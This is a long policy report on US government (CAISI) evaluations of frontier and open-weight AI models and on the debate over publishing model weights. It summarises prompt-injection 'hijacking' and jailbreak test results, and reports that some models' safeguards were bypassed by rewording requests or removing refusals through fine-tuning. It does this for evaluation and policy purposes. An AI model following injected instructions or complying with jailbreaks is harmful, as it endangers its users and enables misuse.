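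The centre has been renamed, but its tasks have remained similar. The tasks listed in June 2025 by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, included voluntary agreements with developers and guidelines for measuring and improving security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current tasks. The centre is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems and compares American and foreign models.

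CAISI also has a promotional role. It represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the government considers burdensome, and it works with NIST staff to ensure American dominance of international standards. This role might make CAISI reluctant to publish unfavorable findings about American models, though there is no public evidence that it has suppressed any.

### The agreements with developers

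CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. The AI Safety Institute announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the best public account of how CAISI tests models. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

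Of the five companies in these announcements, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also publish open weights. The announcements do not include Meta, NVIDIA, Ai2, Arcee AI, Reflection AI or Thinking Machines Lab. These companies may have signed agreements since, or without an announcement, but most of the main American open-weight developers have no publicly announced agreement for CAISI to test their models.

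### American open-weight models in the public record

NIST's list of CAISI news and updates includes several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models but none of an American one, before or after release. Meta's Muse Spark Open doesn't appear on it. The list is incomplete, since it omits CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, so an unlisted test of an American open-weight model may exist.

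CAISI may well have tested American open-weight models privately. By May 2026 it had published only a handful of its 40-odd evaluations, and the rest could easily include a test of an OpenAI or Google open model. The lack of a published report is therefore only weak evidence that CAISI hasn't tested one. But it leaves a hospital choosing a model, or a rival developer estimating marginal risk, with no government test result showing what an American open model could do in the worst case. And if CAISI did raise a concern before a release, the public can't tell whether the developer acted on it.

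CAISI's test results can be made public. Under its old name, CAISI tested a closed American model before release with its British counterpart, and the two published the results.

The nearest thing to a public CAISI result for American open weights is the set of scores it gave gpt-oss for comparison. CAISI included gpt-oss in its evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of Kimi K2 Thinking that December. In the later evaluation, CAISI reported these hacking scores:

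| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 42.2% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Cybench | 49.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% |

gpt-oss did better than Kimi K2 Thinking on one test and worse on the other, and on Cybench it slightly outscored the closed Claude Opus 4. That supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was not far ahead of other open models. But a yardstick score is much less than a safety test. It doesn't tell a developer whether fine-tuning would take the model above a ceiling, and in this case it came too late to affect the release.

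Even this use of American open models seems to have ended. In the score tables CAISI published for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026, every American model is closed.

An American open model could also reach CAISI through federal procurement. NIST's updates mention an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation of models at that stage. Such a test could keep agencies from buying a bad model, but it would not prevent misuse elsewhere if the weights were already public.

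### The tests of Chinese models

The 2025 Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI has published at least six, five of which are in the table.

| Chinese model | CAISI's results published | American models compared | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | behind the best American model on almost every test |
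| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | about eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 23, 2026 | leading closed models | better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the frontier |

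The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks and covered ability, cost, popularity, political content and two kinds of security. In a hijacking test, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works for someone else. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a jailbreaking test, the user words a request to get around the model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's summary gives a single figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did by itself.

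Hijacking mainly endangers the people who use a model. Jailbreaking is more relevant to catastrophic misuse, but it matters less for open-weight models because an attacker can remove the refusals altogether. Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but the government clearly also meant the report to discourage people from using Chinese models.

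The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro best shows what a government tester can add. DeepSeek's own results indicated that its model matched American models about two months older. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the lead was 34 points. The gap may be wider on PortBench because the test is harder, or because DeepSeek trained for the public tests, which American developers are also tempted to do.

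To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits them to the results with this formula:

chance that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then puts abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, that 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of success, or odds of about 14 to 1.

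The overall score is a poor guide to danger, though. The score for DeepSeek V4 Pro weighted hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, so a model could become much better at hacking while its score rose only a little. The only hacking result in that evaluation was an estimate from part of one benchmark.

### What CAISI measured in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The hacking result agrees with UK AISI's result on short tasks.

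| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Olympiad-level science questions | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |

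GLM-5.2 was close to the closed models in science but far behind them in writing attacks. (The joint assessment of Kimi K3 later gave GLM-5.2 a slightly higher ExploitBench score.)

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2's safeguards would stop someone trying to misuse it. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker who left out their purpose would therefore have little need to remove the model's refusals.

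GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether those answers were right. Apart from general science exams, the report contains no measure of the model's biological ability, so developers can't use it to judge how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a pathogen. This is a large gap in what CAISI has published, since biosecurity is one of the risks it is meant to focus on. There are good reasons to keep some biological results secret, but CAISI could publish a score without the questions.

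### Whether American weights get the same scrutiny

American models may get more private scrutiny than Chinese ones, because CAISI can examine them before release, with their safeguards reduced, and can talk to the people who built them. But Chinese open-weight models get more public scrutiny. Anyone can read how GLM-5.2 responds to sensitive biological questions, while NIST's updates include nothing similar for gpt-oss, Nemotron or Muse Spark Open.

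Some of this difference is defensible. American companies take part voluntarily, and they might stop if CAISI published embarrassing results. Chinese developers have signed no such agreement, so CAISI loses little cooperation by criticising them. American developers also often publish their own evaluations, whereas Z.ai reported no results of its own for hacking or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2.

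The argument for confidentiality is much weaker once a company publishes its weights. Anyone with the hardware can then measure the model, including rivals and foreign intelligence services, so publishing a hacking score gives them little they couldn't find out themselves. CAISI could offer to test American open-weight models privately before release if developers let it publish a short report, like the one on GLM-5.2, on the day the weights come out. A developer that declined would at least have to explain why.

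A public score for an American open-weight model would also improve marginal-risk comparisons. A developer that uses CAISI's recent figures as its baseline can currently compare its model only with Chinese open models and American closed ones. If the most capable open-weight model for some dangerous task were American, these figures would not include it.

### What a test of open weights needs

CAISI tests a hosted model by sending it tasks through the developer's service. For the American models in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured ability with the filters outside the model switched off. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers. It checked this set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

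Running the weights independently is better than relying on a service because the tester knows exactly which model it has, but it still isn't a worst-case test. CAISI states that it tested no version with the built-in refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. It also doesn't describe any fine-tuning for harm of the kind OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These gaps may matter little for hacking, since GLM-5.2 didn't refuse to write attacks, but they could matter a lot in biology, where removing refusals made a large difference to gpt-oss.

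A proper test before release would go roughly like this:

1. The developer gives CAISI the exact weights it plans to publish, or lets CAISI fine-tune them on the developer's machines.
2. CAISI confirms that the model runs correctly by repeating some of the developer's own results.
3. It removes the refusals and trains separate copies for hacking and biology.
4. It gives those copies and the best public models the same tests.
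5. The developer waits for the results before it uploads anything.

The weights need strong protection throughout, because a leak would make them public before the developer had decided whether to release them. Hardware is also a problem, because fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes several times more memory than running the model, and the largest open models fill a server just to run. A developer could lend CAISI its machines, but the developer might then see test questions that CAISI wants to keep private.

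Time is probably the scarcest resource. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, without doing any fine-tuning. Adding fine-tuning would probably take the total to more than a month. If an open-weight developer gets a bad result even a week after release, it can't recall the weights.

Two Chinese releases show what a short delay can achieve. Moonshot AI opened its service for Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the interval and published their results on July 23. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI hasn't given a public warning like this about an American open model. However, the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to some of their hacking tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

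Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights came out, and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. A delay helps only if the developer is prepared to act on the test results, and Z.ai's doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding fits what CAISI had seen in GLM-5.2.

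### Staff, budget and classified work

NIST's description of CAISI doesn't include its budget or staff numbers, so it's hard to judge how many open-weight tests the centre could run at once. It published four evaluations of Chinese models between May and September 2026 alongside its private work, which suggests a reasonably capable team. Fine-tuning every large American open model for harm would take much more work.

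Classified access is somewhat better documented. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. CAISI works with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, among others. Classified testing matters most for biological and chemical weapons, where a realistic test may be dangerous to share. Some results will therefore never be public, which is one innocent explanation for the missing American reports.

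CAISI may soon have to share its role. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. The Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If closed developers dominated that organisation, open-weight companies would have good reason to prefer testing by CAISI.

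CAISI is also working on how to measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person. On November 24 it released a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until February 22, 2027 ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI). Such guidance could help open-weight developers in particular, because the hardest release decisions depend on uplift, while CAISI's published evaluations score what a model does alone.

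## Objections from safety researchers and the replies

Prominent critics of open weights, few of whom want a ban, object to publishing models near the frontier before anyone has shown that doing so is safe. They also object to a federal policy that encourages such releases while leaving safety tests voluntary. Supporters reply that closed models are dangerous too, and that restricting open ones would create new problems.

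The dispute intensified in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley by nearly matching the best American models. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's statement

On July 24, Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign, though Google and OpenAI also depend on selling access to closed models.

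The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't ask for mandatory tests before release. They favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is a reasonable rule for products that a company can fix or recall. Open weights can't be recalled after release, so by the time a harm was demonstrated, it would be too late to keep the model private.

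Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement published by the company that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he didn't consider such bans useful. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers.

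Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one China trains in secret for its army and security services. His secondary worry is that people could misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models could have serious alignment problems (behaviour that their developers did not intend). He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, but he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using open-weight models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

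He proposes instead that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. He also proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks these would have to be global to be effective.

| | Industry letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
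| Ban on open weights | against | against |
| Wider access and customer control | a major benefit | agrees |
| Tests before release | proposes no requirement | mandatory for capable models, open and closed |
| Developing safeguards | easier when outsiders can study the weights | may be harder with open weights |
| Distillation | legitimate, but the law should target unlawful copying | policy should target industrial-scale copying |
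| Chip sales to China | not mentioned | against |

Amodei and the signatories disagree less than the missing signature suggests. He rejects the claim that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories wrote only that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. On open weights themselves, their main practical disagreement is over mandatory testing.

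Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails a test. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander called Amodei's statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking ability within a year. By then, Amodei's praise for models without dangerous capabilities might not apply to the best open ones. If failing a test prevented publication, Amodei's proposal would ban the release of the models that failed, though not open weights as such.

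### Mistakes that last

Özcan and colleagues worry that developers and governments may not discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until it is public and people have misused it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that publishing a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Hardly anyone disputes this objection's first premise, that tests before release sometimes miss dangerous abilities. The second premise, that a mistaken release could do much more harm than waiting, is plausible for a model that would be the first to offer a dangerous ability, but not for most open models.

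The signatories of the industry letter reply that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that a thief would face none of the legal and commercial pressures on a legitimate developer. But as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. A spy agency that stole a model would also have good reason not to share it, whereas publication gives the weights to everyone.

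Distillation is a better example for the supporters. Amodei himself thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and many of the companies that use it publish their weights. A closed American model can therefore help produce an open Chinese one. This reduces the benefit of keeping weights private, but a lead of a few months may still be enough to fix important software.

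### Safeguards and outside research

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the bluntest objection. Part of his response to the letter, in *AI #179 Part 2*, is headed "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". His premise is that anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards its developer added.

Tech Against Terrorism asked AI models to help prepare terrorist attacks in a pilot test published in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful uplift, even with guardrails in place. The article concludes that attackers can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model, so publishing one may be "catastrophically irreversible".

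Most of the evidence supports Mowshowitz's premise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research on training models to lose dangerous knowledge and resist relearning it. The best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. But the same document reports better results from removing hazardous material before training, and Amodei mentions other promising methods. "Nothing can fix this" is therefore probably too strong, though no developer has yet demonstrated a fix in a near-frontier model.

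Supporters reply that outsiders need open weights to study and test models properly. Tse and colleagues also recognise this benefit. Without open weights, the public would depend more on what developers choose to reveal about their products.

The signatories compare this to open-source software, where wide scrutiny has often improved security, but the comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer can read source code and repair a flaw in it, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights in the same way. If a published model can explain how to make a pathogen, discovering this doesn't remove the information from copies people have already downloaded. Open study also helps attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

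Open weights do benefit research, but researchers often don't need the newest ones. They can learn a lot from smaller or older models, and a developer can give vetted researchers full access before it publishes anything. These alternatives work less well for studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, because older models don't exhibit it and the developer still chooses who gets vetted access.

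### Rare successes in biology

Amodei worries that biology will strongly favour attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, one success could be enough for a catastrophe, even if nearly all attempts fail.

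Suppose 1,000 people try to start a pandemic with a model's help, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the model were closed and its developer stopped 900 of them, the chance would fall to about 10%. Imperfect safeguards can therefore greatly reduce the risk. But if those 900 could switch to an equally capable public model, the chance would return to 63%, so withholding the new model would not reduce the risk.

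Lambert gives the supporters' reply in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalls that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 passed. He also argues that few attackers can afford to run the largest models. His rough guess was that a model on the scale of Mythos would need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day to run. He thinks such a model would give the best attackers better tools without handing "a nuke to every teenager" on the internet.

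The cost of running a model is less reassuring than it was when Lambert wrote in April 2026. Eight newer chips can run Kimi K3, and renting them might cost about $1,000 a day. Kimi K3 is weaker than Mythos, but it shows that attackers may need much less hardware than Lambert expected. A small group might also need the model for only a few days.

Lambert considers the biological fears about GPT-4 more hypothetical than today's danger from hacking, while Amodei emphasises biology. Lambert concedes that hacking may prove to be a red line, and that publishing text models above a certain level of ability could become "morally grey". He and Amodei therefore agree that some models might be too dangerous to publish, but disagree about which evidence is worrying enough.

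### Who carries the risk

Özcan and colleagues see a major problem in safety practices being voluntary, because one company can publish what another would withhold as too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues add that developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. A company gains users and publicity from a release, but an attack would mostly hurt other people. It's also unclear who would be accountable if someone else had modified the model.

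A policy that promotes release without requiring tests does nothing to correct this imbalance. Exempting open models from the August 2026 review strengthens the objection, because it removes even the informal pressure to let the government examine them before release.

Jack Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, describes a broader problem in *Import AI 465*. He says most AI safety policy assumes that a small number of companies control the leading models, so governments can intervene through those companies. Powerful open weights undermine that assumption, though he also expects them to bring a vast range of benefits.

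The usual reply is that control by a few companies is itself dangerous. The signatories argue that it weakens competition and creates single points of failure. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that focusing on keeping bad actors out gives a few Silicon Valley companies more power and distracts from strengthening computer systems against attack. Lambert considers it untenable to rely on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

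This is a serious argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if they were closed. But open weights spread power unevenly, because many people can use and adapt a model while only a few organisations can afford to train the next one. Open weights also don't eliminate single points of failure, because a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it, as Tse and colleagues point out.

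Mandatory tests need not concentrate power much if a public body runs them and weaker models are exempt. They would still cost a small frontier developer proportionally more than Google.

### If America withdrew

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes the fullest case against an American withdrawal from open-weight models. Hedlin argues that closed American models couldn't replace open ones for users who want lower prices, control over their data or the ability to modify a model, so those users would turn to Chinese models. He thinks the United States is well placed to make open models safer because it has strong safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. He also expects safety negotiations with China to be easier if both countries have frontier open models to regulate.

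Others also object to a ban on Chinese models. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, which signed the letter, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Chinese developers are unlikely to stop publishing in any case. Lambert reported in July that Xi Jinping had publicly committed China's AI industry to open source.

There is some evidence that the Chinese alternatives are less safe. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. But CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, so the result depends partly on how testers word the task.

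Hedlin's argument is persuasive against a ban, which Amodei, Bengio and Özcan don't propose. It is much weaker against mandatory testing, which would delay most American releases without ending them. It also assumes that American open models are safer than the Chinese ones they would replace. The fact that American models refuse more often doesn't establish this, since attackers can remove the refusals. Among American developers, only OpenAI is known to have reported a worst-case test of a frontier open model before release. American researchers could also share better safeguards by publishing their methods without near-frontier weights. Hedlin could fairly reply that new methods spread faster when they are built into models that people want to use.

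### Facts that evidence could settle

Researchers could resolve several of these disagreements fairly soon:

- To learn whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, developers could pay outside teams to attack them with a realistic budget.
- To compare open and closed models, the same testers could attempt the same harmful tasks through a monitored service and with downloaded weights. Companies could also publish how often they detect and stop misuse.
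- To find out how much safety research needs near-frontier weights, researchers could repeat important studies on older open models and see which findings change.
- To check whether American releases displace Chinese models, analysts could compare usage before and after a major release such as Muse Spark Open.

Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, or infer much about it from the absence of one so far. Even if the chance had been 5% every year since GPT-2, there would still be about a 70% chance of seven years without one. Past false alarms are therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but they are not strong evidence that the risk is small.

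*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. These predictions are useful because they make it harder to reinterpret an attack afterwards, but there might be no decisive evidence for or against them until an attack happens.

There is also little evidence on whether open weights worsen alignment risks. Amodei counts alignment problems among the dangers of powerful models and thinks open weights may increase the risk. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears.

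### Disagreements about values

Suppose everyone agreed that a release had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that killed ten million people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. Someone who judges a release by its expected effects might approve if the model would probably save more than 1,000 lives through better medicine. Someone else might object that a company has no right to impose this risk on people who never agreed to it. More testing could change the estimate, but it couldn't settle that disagreement.

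Who should bear the burden of proof is also partly a question of values. The industry letter's signatories prefer to wait for demonstrated harm, which may allow a disaster, while Özcan and colleagues propose requiring developers to demonstrate safety first, which may block the release of a useful model that would have harmed nobody.

People also disagree about how responsible a developer is for misuse of its model when someone else would have released a similar one anyway. Some hold the developer responsible only for the harm its release adds. Others think it shares responsibility for an attack that uses its model, even if the attacker could have used a competitor's. Better data on substitutes could show how often the two views lead to different decisions, but not which view is right.

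## Estimating whom a withheld release would delay

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. If attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, keeping the weights private may mostly delay the defenders. Commey's mathematical analysis of this problem is a good way to organise a release decision, but its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

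### Three groups and their substitutes

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will work to get around a restriction. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software, often with little money.

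Each group has an acquisition rate, λ (lambda), which measures how quickly its members find an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the model. The average wait is 1/λ years. Rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.50 for theft and 0.45 for foreign releases has an overall rate of 0.95.

Commey assumes that the chance of finding a substitute in the next month stays the same however long someone has already waited. The chance of still lacking one after t years is then exp(−λt), the formula for radioactive decay. If the model would add an amount q to a group's ability, the group's expected gain from immediate release, compared with withholding, is:

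gain after t years = q·exp(−λt)

The table uses Commey's illustrative rates, with t = 1 year and q = 1 for everyone.

| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Gain from release after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | no substitute | 1.00 |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, because more of those attackers than defenders would already have had a substitute. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they would otherwise have had nothing. Anyone who argues for openness by considering only state hackers and defenders therefore leaves out the group that gains most.

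The defenders' lead over sophisticated attackers is also fragile. Elsewhere in his analysis, Commey assumes the model is slightly more useful to those attackers (q = 1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which brings their gains to 0.43 and 0.47.

### Why the lag between models is not a substitution time

If sophisticated attackers find a substitute in 5.5 months on average, their λ is 12 ÷ 5.5, or about 2.18, and their gain from release after one year falls to about 0.11. By then, withholding would do little against them. After three months their gain would still be 0.58, so even a short delay helps if defenders can use the time.

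The figure of 5.5 months is the midpoint of the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI measured between open and closed models in hacking. Putting that lag straight into the formula would be a mistake, because it compares the release dates of models with similar scores, while substitution time is how long a particular group takes to obtain an adequate model by any route and get it working. Substitution time could be close to zero for a spy agency that has already stolen the weights, and several years for a group that can't run a large model. Commey says that the evidence does not establish the rates for either attackers or defenders.

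The formula also fits public releases badly. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, everyone with suitable hardware could get it on the same day. If a comparable model came out exactly 5.5 months after the withheld one would have, no attacker or defender able to run it would still be behind at one year. Commey acknowledges that his formula rules out such common shocks. The case for release is strongest when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, but a foreign open release gives both groups one at the same time. Any remaining difference between them has to come from theft, hardware, skill or legal limits on what defenders may use.

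### What can reverse the ranking

A gain in ability does not by itself make anyone safer or less safe, since that depends on what each group does with it. In Commey's comparison, release is better over the chosen period if the defenders' gain, times the protection they get from each unit of ability, exceeds the sum of:

- the sophisticated attackers' gain, times the harm they do with each unit;
- the opportunistic attackers' gain, times the harm they do with each unit;
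- any irreversible losses.

If a unit of ability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated attackers' hands, the gains in the table give release a net benefit of 0.11, excluding opportunistic attackers. Since opportunistic attackers gain 1, release does more harm than good if they do even an eighth as much harm per unit as sophisticated attackers. Irreversible losses would make release worse still.

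The number of defenders who would get the model can instead favor releasing it. Thousands of maintainers look after code, languages and systems that a few selected companies would never examine. If many of them used a published model well, they could provide much more protection than one laboratory could with the same model.

Attackers don't always find substitutes faster than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders have a substitution rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.2, and the attackers gain 3.7 times as much from release. In another, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more from release, because the model is five times as useful to them.

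Withholding a release does not delay a foreign state that already has an equally good model, so only preventing misuse by others and avoiding irreversible losses can justify the disadvantage to defenders.

Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. He counted how often each policy did best:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
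| Give selected defenders access first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model behind a controlled service | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges himself. Controlled access did best in 32.3% of combinations when he widened the ranges, and in only 7.7% when he narrowed them.

The results depended more on opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of attackers' substitution rates. A developer that argues for release because China will soon have a similar model therefore addresses only part of the problem, perhaps not the largest part.

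### When early access for defenders helps

A developer can also let selected defenders use a model before publishing its weights. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested that developers could agree on a standard window, such as 90 days, in which major software companies would search their own systems for flaws.

Such a window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection (so they take 1/μ years on average) and τ the length of the window in years. Commey's formula is:

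chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

His illustrative value for μ is 2.5, an average of just under five months. It gives these results:

| Length of window | Attackers need 12.6 months on average | Attackers need 5.5 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% | 37% |
| One year | 70% | 53% |

In a 30-day window, the attackers' speed hardly matters because most defenders don't finish in time. A longer window helps, but not enough if defenders are very slow. If they took two years on average and attackers took three months, even an unlimited window would work only one time in nine. Biology is probably closer to this case than software is. If a defence took three years on average and attackers took 12.6 months, a one-year window would work 19% of the time.

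*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for early access. It treats security as a race in which an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. When both sides get the same better model, attacks become more frequent and defenders end up hardly better off. In the paper's calculation, giving Claude Mythos Preview to defenders alone for about 168 days reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing it to everyone at once.

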